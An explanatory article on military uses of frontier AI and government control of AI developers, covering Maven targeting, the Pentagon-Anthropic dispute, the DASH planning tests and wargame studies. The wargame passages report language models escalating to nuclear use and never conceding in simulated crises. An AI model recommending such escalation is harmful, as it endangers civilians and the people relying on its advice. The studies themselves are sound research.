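# Military uses of advanced AI and state control of frontier AI development

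## What governments can control in frontier AI, and why armed forces want it

Military uses of advanced AI are the tasks that armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories give to general-purpose AI models, such as summarizing reports, finding flaws in software, drafting plans and helping with scientific work. State control of frontier AI development is a government's power to decide how a company trains, keeps, releases or lets others use the most capable of those models, whether or not it owns the company. The two subjects are connected because private companies build nearly all of these models and sell them mostly to civilians, so an armed force that relies on one depends on a supplier whose plans and ethical limits it does not set. This became a practical issue in the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over what the military may do with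 Anthropic's Claude models.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train one, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, runs text, computer code and images through them, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

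Lawmakers need a definition of frontier AI that is easier to check than "most capable". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations of training (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later retraining. The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A company can therefore tell before it starts training whether its model will meet the threshold. But as computing gets cheaper and the frontier advances, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The Act requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from January 2027.

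The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Donald Trump signed on June 2, instead has agencies build a classified test of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test comes closer to measuring what worries a government, but a developer learns whether its model is covered only once there is a model to test, and it may not be allowed to see the full test.

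Few organizations can train frontier models. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, counts three or four private ones. In November 2026, *AI #195*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, listed new models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol) and Google (Hydrogen and Neon). It put Astra level with Fable on one index of general capability and three points behind on another. When models are this close, a military buyer can go to a second supplier if the first one refuses.

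Most military software is very different from frontier models. A missile seeker, for instance, is the sensor and program in a missile's nose that pick out a target and steer toward it. Engineers build it only for that job, so it can't do unrelated tasks such as translation. It runs on a small computer without outside help, and engineers test it against requirements that the armed force wrote. A government that wants a better seeker orders one, and it usually decides who else may buy it. A frontier model already exists when an armed force seeks to use it, banks and hospitals use the same weights, and the developer's terms of use apply.

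Armed forces want frontier AI because much of a headquarters' work is reading, writing and calculation, and one model can serve many desks that would otherwise each need a separate program. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay written after the June order, lists cyber operations, support for targeting, autonomous systems, logistics and strategic warning as functions for which the military could come to depend on frontier models. Whether a cheaper model would work as well depends on the function.

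### How much of the work the model does

Reports that an army "uses AI" for some task leave out the most important detail, who reads the result before anyone acts on it. For example, a unit might receive 2,000 intercepted messages a day and have to summarize them.

When a model assists an analyst, she opens a message, asks the model for a draft summary, compares the draft with the original and signs it. The model saves her typing and perhaps some translation. If it mistakes a joke for a threat, she can catch the error because she has the original message in front of her.

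Under supervised automation, the analyst still controls the process but no longer controls each summary. The model summarizes all 2,000 messages and files the summaries itself, while she checks a sample and can correct the output or stop it. If she has time to check 40, she has a one in fifty chance of seeing any given bad summary, unless something else draws her attention to it.

Full automation removes the human check. The model selects messages to summarize, writes the summaries and passes them to the next person or system, and people learn of a mistake from its consequences.

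The same weights can do all three. The difference is in how the unit arranges its work, so testing the model alone cannot show how safe the arrangement is. A unit can also slide from supervision into full automation without any formal decision, simply because the volume of messages doubles without a matching increase in analysts.

### The things a government can take hold of

A frontier model passes through several stages on its way to a user, and a government can intervene at each of them.

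Of the things governments can control, chips and data centers are the easiest to find. jhallard compares frontier developers to heavy industry because of the land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines they control. A single frontier training run takes many thousands of advanced chips, which is hard to hide, though Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that this could change. A state that allocates chips can decide who trains frontier models without taking a stake in any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government might use emergency production powers to buy up or direct so much computing capacity that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. This would resemble nationalization, though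 the companies' ownership would not change. She adds that the feasibility of this step is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A government can also regulate the training run itself, the weeks or months in which the chips adjust the weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government of planned runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by California's governor and published in November 2026, that goes further. It recommends that the state have authority to cap recursive self-improvement (AI systems training more powerful successors on their own) and to order emergency shutdowns. These powers would let the state control development before any customer has seen a product.

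A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer can monitor customers who use the model through its service, refuse their requests and cut them off, but it has no such control over someone who has the weights and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. For this reason, Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that if China is stealing weights from American companies, which he thinks is entirely possible, Beijing has fuller access to those models than Washington does. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights unless their own government helps.

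A developer can choose how widely to release a model. It can use the model only in-house, give it to chosen partners, sell access to the public, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos, a model strong at finding software flaws, to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software.

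Governments can also influence which uses of a model are permitted. A developer can forbid certain uses through a contract term called a usage restriction, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A government can add its own prohibitions or insist that the developer drop some of its restrictions.

A government can own part of a company without controlling it. A state with a tenth of the shares and no special rights, for example, may have no say over what the company releases. A government may also be able to give orders to a company in which it owns no shares. Trump raised the idea of government stakes in leading AI developers in June 2026, after his administration had taken one in the chipmaker Intel.

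### From reporting to ownership

State control can take six forms. From least to most intrusive, they are reporting, pre-release testing, release authority, assured access, direction of research, and ownership. A hypothetical developer called Alder can show what each means in practice. Alder sells its only frontier model to banks, hospitals and the army, and its contracts forbid using the model to choose targets.

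Under a reporting duty, Alder must give officials information but still makes its own decisions. California's Act imposes this kind of duty. If Alder's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that its model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Alder must also publish a report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from Alder's internal use of its models. It will need a compliance office to do this. The Act has little bearing on Alder's army contract, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

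In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before customers get it. Trump's June order sets up a voluntary version, in which Alder could give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Alder would choose those partners together with the government. Under the White House text, nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Alder therefore loses some time and secrecy but may still release a model that the testers dislike. It may not feel free to do so, however, since The Cairo Review cites reports of executives who now believe the government expects early access. Companies can also bring in their own testers. Under a separate White House accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want an independent oversight committee to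 hold its first meeting by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December. Trump called the accord morally binding, meaning that no court will enforce it.

Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available. Once the state has it, Alder can finish a model and judge it safe but still be unable to sell it. Alder's costs mount while officials deliberate, and it may permanently lose customers to a competitor that gets permission first. Officials have reason to be slow because they now carry the blame for a bad release.

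Assured access is a government's guarantee that it can use a model when and how it needs to, regardless of the developer's wishes. Alder's ban on choosing targets would no longer apply to the army. The company might have to place a copy of its weights on a military network, keep an old version running because a headquarters has built its procedures around it, and reserve computing capacity for a crisis. The banks and hospitals would notice no change until that crisis. Assured access could hurt a developer with strong convictions about weapons more than a delayed release would, and one that cares mainly about sales less, so the order of these two steps is only approximate.

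A state that directs research can shape models that do not exist yet. Officials might tell Alder to train its next model on radar data, and its researchers would then need security clearances, which some could not get. The state can also use this power to limit research, as with the cap on self-improvement proposed in California.

At the last step, the state owns Alder or commands it directly. Managers answer to officials, shareholders have been compensated or are suing, and no private party can refuse the state's demands. Hastings-Woodhouse examines the extreme case, a single US project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. Barnett and Scher compare a national project of this kind with light regulation of private companies. They estimate that the project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, since fewer people would have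 access to dangerous models, but that the risk of losing control of the AI would stay high and the risk of war would rise. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and Barnett and Scher reject both arrangements in favor of an international halt. Still, their comparison shows that moving a model from private to state control does not by itself make it behave as intended.

Hard nationalization is this last step, in which the state takes ownership or direct command of a frontier developer. In soft nationalization, the developer stays privately owned while the government builds up control through contracts, rules, access rights and pressure. There is no clear point at which regulation becomes soft nationalization. A reporting duty alone hardly qualifies, since banks and airlines also report to regulators and are not considered nationalized. A developer subject to release authority, assured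 access and directed research, however, retains little beyond its private ownership. Usage also varies. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from R Street, a think tank that opposes both kinds, applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. Under that usage, a state could hold release authority over every frontier model in the country without having nationalized any developer.

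### Danger and dependence

A state may intervene because a model is dangerous if others control it, or because the state needs the model itself. Ackerman (2026) gives the first reason in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, where he likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A general who has rebuilt his planning staff around a model would give the second reason, because he depends on the model and would be alarmed to lose it.

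Suppose Alder's next model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water utilities. An official worried about danger wants the release postponed until the utilities have repaired their systems. She wants the weights stored in as few places as possible, and she is glad that Alder trained the model to refuse requests for attacks. An official in charge of military cyber operations sees the same test results and wants the model on a dozen networks this week, with the refusals removed, and a more capable successor by spring. Each copy he obtains is another that a foreign intelligence service could steal. He also considers Alder's usage restrictions an obstacle, while she considers them a safeguard. Deleting the model would resolve her concern but deprive him of a capability he wants.

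Other measures fit either reason. In both cases, a government would want to keep thieves away from the weights and see the model early, so it is hard to tell from such a measure alone which reason lies behind it. Trump's June order reflects both reasons. It has agencies test models for dangerous cyber skills, and it tells officials to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to those models where appropriate. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, also has both reasons. It defends government networks and, according to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, was using Mythos by early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

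## Intelligence analysis and target selection

Intelligence analysts use photographs, intercepted messages and other reports to judge an opponent's capabilities and intentions, and targeting staffs use those judgments to choose what to strike. In the US military, both groups now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven puts sensor data, maps and lists of available weapons on one screen. It grew out of a 2017 project to label objects in drone video. It ran for years without a frontier model, so its history helps show what such models add to older software.

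### From sensor to strike

The US military divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a satellite photographs a valley where an opponent may be hiding a mobile missile launcher.

To find the launcher, an analyst uses a computer-vision model, a program trained on labeled pictures of military objects. It scans the photograph and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. Analysts could not review all the available imagery by hand. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. A language model lets the analyst search the results in plain English, such as by asking for every box within a night's drive of a certain depot.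 The analyst still decides whether each box contains a launcher or something that resembles one, such as a timber truck.

Fixing the launcher means establishing exactly what and where it is. Software calculates its coordinates from the camera's position and angle, then places radar returns and intercepted signals on the same spot on the map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was already feeding Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. A language model can search the written sources, such as informants' reports, for mentions of the valley. The analyst judges whether the sources agree and whether they are independent, since two reports may come from the same informant.

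Once the launcher moves, tracking software matches it from one video frame to the next and from one sensor to another. Language models are of little use for this second-by-second tracking, but Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. They might find, for example, that the launcher returns to the same shed every night. An officer decides whether the drone watching the launcher should stay or go elsewhere.

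In the "target" step, staff decide whether to strike and with what. Maven's recommendation algorithm uses ordinary calculation to rank aircraft and missile units by distance, fuel and time to strike. Blue outlines on the map mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A language model can summarize the file on the launcher and draft several courses of action. People have to decide whether the launcher is a lawful target, how much harm to nearby civilians to accept, and whether to approve the strike. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story.

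To attack a target, a user sends the order from the same screen and a unit fires. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that staffs used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to reach this point. This step does not require a language model. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a further human order, are a separate technology.

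Finally, analysts assess the damage. Software lines up images from before and after the strike, and a language model can draft the report. A person decides whether to strike again. If the assessment is wrong, the next crew may risk their lives attacking a target that is already destroyed, or a working launcher may come off the target list.

### Reading what nobody had time to read

Most intelligence work never leads to a strike, and much of it involves language. A unit that receives 2,000 intercepted messages a day, for example, may have enough linguists for only a few hundred. A language model can translate all of them and rank them by how urgent they seem, which leaves the linguists free to check names, slang and jokes in the most urgent ones. The danger is that the model ranks an important message too low, and nobody will discover the mistake unless the linguists also spot-check low-ranked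 messages.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before tools like Maven's, analysts spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest on collecting data. One of Maven's language-model tools now lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. CSIS reports that another helps staff search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

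When a model drafts the assessment itself, small changes in wording matter. Analysts choose words such as "possibly" with care, but a summary may drop them. If a report describes a building as possibly military and the summary calls it military, the next analyst will be more certain than the report justifies. If she receives two summaries of the same report, she may also mistake them for two separate sources.

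The same tools could let a state monitor a whole population. Suppose it records a million phone calls a day, each three minutes long. Listening to all of them would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts, and few states could hire that many. Software that transcribes the calls and a language model that summarizes them and links them to names replace most of the listeners. Anthropic bans only domestic mass surveillance and permits foreign-intelligence analysis, according to the conservative site RedState's account of the September ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

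### Maven and GenAI.mil in late 2026

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts for their authorized staff since October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard also plans to adopt the system. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to give Maven stable, long-term funding by making it a program of record by the end of September. Maven is now used for much more than targeting, and Stanley listed logistics, readiness and budgeting data among its uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

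The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, and says the Defense Department owns the data in it. But a frontier AI developer supplies the language model inside it.

GenAI.mil is a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A senior official said in September that more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

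That number is weak evidence about use in intelligence or combat. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the portal's first chatbot handled sensitive but unclassified data, and users praised it for writing memos, slides and award packages. Some service members doubted it could do more, and some officials worried about invented answers. Pentagon officials have also boasted of using it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

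The Pentagon office in charge of Maven, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office this fall after Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official writing. Stanley still runs it and says its programs continue unchanged. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only him and his deputy, and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. An anonymous source told her that the previous director, an Army colonel, no longer has the job. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which official is responsible for the software behind a bad strike.

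### How much faster, and on what evidence

The best-known figure for how much Maven reduces staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

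Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. It did not compare two cells working on the same targets, one with the software and one without. The corps fired at practice targets, while the Iraq cell worked in a war. She was studying how the Army got the software built, and she left out operational details because units were using it. So the figures suggest a large saving in labor but do not measure it precisely or show how often either cell was wrong.

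They also predate Claude's arrival. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS identifies Anthropic as the first frontier developer on those networks. The corps therefore almost certainly achieved its savings without a frontier model. The evidence for what language models add is much weaker. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

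In 2024, Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike. By March 2026, the head of the imagery agency was saying that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone still has to judge each recommendation. If 20 people split an hour's 1,000 recommendations equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

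### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Straits Times (*US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*). Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation (*AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro*). The court record shows that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, RedState reports, but it identifies that operation through press reports that the company submitted. The public still does not know what Claude did, and the task may have been as routine as summarizing documents.

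Officials have confirmed more about Iran. Stanley said publicly that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

The evidence for Claude's part in the campaign comes from unnamed sources. Two people familiar with the planning told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude built in, proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary by the Turkish outlet Anews, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). They described the combined system, so Claude may have proposed targets or only sorted and described what other software found. A senior Pentagon official claimed that the military also used xAI's Grok in the strikes, according to another Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran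 saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

Hours before the bombing began, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The military kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement. One of the Post's sources said that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use government powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. That would have meant imposing assured access in the middle of a war. Opponents can use these models too. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

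*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still striking US forces in the region nearly nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven can help a staff hit more targets in a day, but hitting them will not necessarily end the war.

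One strike killed 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Asked about it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*. His answer leaves open whether a model, an outdated map or a human judgment put the school on a target list. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the developer's view does not establish the cause either.

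### How mistakes get through

A classifier that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and correctly classifies 95 percent of both targets and non-targets. It will flag 95 targets and miss 5, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only about one in six of the 590 flagged objects will be a target.

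This happens because targets are rare. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same classifier would flag 4,750 of them and 250 other objects, so 95 percent of its list would be correct. A test on a balanced set of pictures can therefore make a system look far more reliable than it will be over a city full of ordinary trucks.

Accuracy also varies with weather and terrain. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and the developers then worked with them to improve it. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert terrain that made up most of its training data.

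Human reviewers are supposed to remove the false alarms. If they reject 90 percent of the 495 and keep every real target, they approve about 50 wrong objects along with the 95 right ones. If they are in a hurry and reject only half, they approve about 248 wrong objects, which make up most of the approved list.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should question it, makes the second outcome more likely. A reviewer sees the system's answer, a box with a label and a set of coordinates, before she looks at the evidence. She can approve it with a click, but rejecting it takes effort and perhaps an explanation to a superior. She will also look less carefully in the afternoon if the system has been right all morning. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems in Iran largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable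 to keep up.

Higher volume makes this worse. With 100,000 objects instead of 10,000, the classifier produces 4,950 false alarms, and the same staff has a tenth of the time for each one. If the rush makes reviewers reject only half of the false alarms instead of 90 percent, they approve about 2,475 wrong objects, fifty times as many as before.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms. If it is also right 95 percent of the time and examines the 590 flagged objects, about 90 real targets and 25 false alarms will remain. This works only if the two sensors make mistakes for different reasons. A good decoy may fool both, and if both rely on an outdated database that lists a clinic as a barracks, their agreement is not evidence that the building is a barracks.

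### Which tasks need a frontier model

Specialized computer vision and ordinary algorithms detect vehicles, track them, calculate coordinates and match aircraft to targets without a frontier model, and they can run on modest computers near the sensor. A cheaper language model is often good enough for office memos and routine summaries, and may be good enough to translate widely spoken languages. A unit that intercepts a rare dialect full of slang has more reason to want the best model available.

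The case for a frontier model is strongest when the work involves many long and contradictory documents, questions nobody planned for, or an opponent's intentions. These are also the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. An analyst can check in seconds whether a model has correctly marked a truck in a photograph, but to check a ten-page assessment she may have to read everything the model read.

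Claude's use in Maven does not by itself prove that Maven needed so capable a model. For a long time, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that adding others took a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply their models, though when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which, if any, would go into Maven. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could measure how much Maven's speed depends on either Claude or a replacement by timing the same targeting exercise with each of them and with no language model.

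## Battle planning, crisis decisions and autonomous weapons

Once a targeting staff has chosen what to strike, planners decide which aircraft go, by what route and in what order. Armed forces have tested AI on this work, and researchers have had language models play a national leader deciding whether to use force. Software also steers some weapons in the last seconds of an attack, when a person may be unable to steer them.

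### From a commander's aim to a plan

Suppose a commander wants an enemy radar out of action before dawn, without losing a crewed aircraft. Planners must turn this one-sentence aim into tasks (find the radar, suppress the missiles that guard it, destroy it) and limits (a deadline, no crewed aircraft within range of those missiles). A language model can draft these tasks and limits.

Next, software matches the tasks to the available forces. Four routes, three tanker aircraft, five escort groups and six departure times make 360 combinations. Most fail, for example because the tanker cannot arrive in time. Ordinary optimization software can discard these and rank the rest by risk, fuel and time. The remaining combinations become courses of action, the military term for candidate plans that state who does what and when. An officer picks one, changes it or rejects them all. If an airfield closes,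 the software runs again.

The most damaging mistake can come at the start. If the commander meant the safety of crewed aircraft as a limit but the software treats it as a preference, the top-ranked plan will be one she would never have approved, even if every later calculation is correct.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested planning tools in 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, reported that in the first experiment, people using the tools handled twice as many problems as before and produced three times as many valid solutions. The problems ranged from striking a target to refueling friendly planes. The Air Force said the machines made errors about as often as people did.

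The task in DASH-2, held in the summer, was to produce detailed plans for striking a set of targets with specified aircraft and weapons. A two-star general told reporters that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some of its plans would not have worked. He described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025). An expert has to look closely to catch a mistake like that.

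The U.S. Air Force's own press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more upbeat. It said that the machines were on par with humans in accuracy, answered in under ten seconds and gave 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* remarks on the difference in tone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, the release says, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At 70 percent, someone would have to find the 1,800 invalid plans among 6,000.

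The best-known result comes from DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September. Seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on harder problems that mixed air operations with space, cyber and electronic warfare. In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that the machines produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. He reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

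That comparison favors the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) points out. Henley calls the results initial and does not say in her account how many plans were scored or who judged them. The simulation could not fully represent weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH-2, so people announced airfield closures and delays manually. One participant, an Air Force lieutenant, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

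Even so, these flaws cannot account for the whole gap between 19 minutes and one minute. DASH shows that software can draft plans for a well-defined problem much faster than a staff can, and probably at least as well in some cases. It does not show that the job needs a frontier model. Developers wrote many of the tools for the first experiment during the exercise, and they had only two weeks to develop those for DASH-2. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, warned that large language models in particular may have trouble with military jargon.

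### Language models in simulated crises

A planning tool takes the decision to fight as given. To see how language models handle that decision, researchers have mostly used games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. In each run, eight imaginary nations, all run by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and the researchers scored every action for severity. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat they made up at most 0.21 percent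 of actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without that training, once explained a launch with the words "We have it! Let's use it", and nuclear attacks made up about 7 percent of its actions.

Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were much closer to the frontier when the paper came out in February. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each player announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

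At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The models could choose from eight concessions, but no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be as mild as an alert, the other de-escalated a quarter of the time.

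GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every match against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won three quarters of the games. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser nuclear step and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes this rule. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going wrong, and accidents always made an action more severe. Accidents happened 46 times, and Payne's totals count the results as the models' own behavior.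 The post also notes that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 percent of its actions. This is compatible with Payne's figure of 95 percent of games, because one strike is enough for a game to count, however long the game. News reports tended to give only the 95 percent figure.

Payne reported his totals openly, and the accident rule can't explain why no model ever conceded anything. But the game's design may have encouraged aggression, because a player won by gaining territory and had no population to answer to.

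### The same model, three different answers

Nobody appears to have rerun Payne's games with newer models. Two studies from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 on nuclear decisions in other ways, with very different results.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision, presented as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and a launch won the game at once. GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English runs, including those in which its side was already winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the runs in which its side was already winning, but never did so when the prompt was in Japanese.

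In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and the wording, repeated every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. They chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

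The same model used nuclear weapons in nearly every run of one test, in about two thirds of its games in another, and almost never in a third test. Touchent's game rewards a launch with certain victory, Payne's puts the model under pressure for many turns, and most of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no winner. A rate of nuclear use therefore describes a model's behavior in a particular game and can't be used to estimate how often the model would recommend a strike to a president.

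Small changes to the prompt within a single test can also affect how often models escalate. In a simulated crisis over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that eight models escalated 10.7 percent of the time at baseline and 28.6 percent after a prompt that encouraged coercion. A prompt about binding rules of international law brought the rate back to 10.9 percent. Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of their escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

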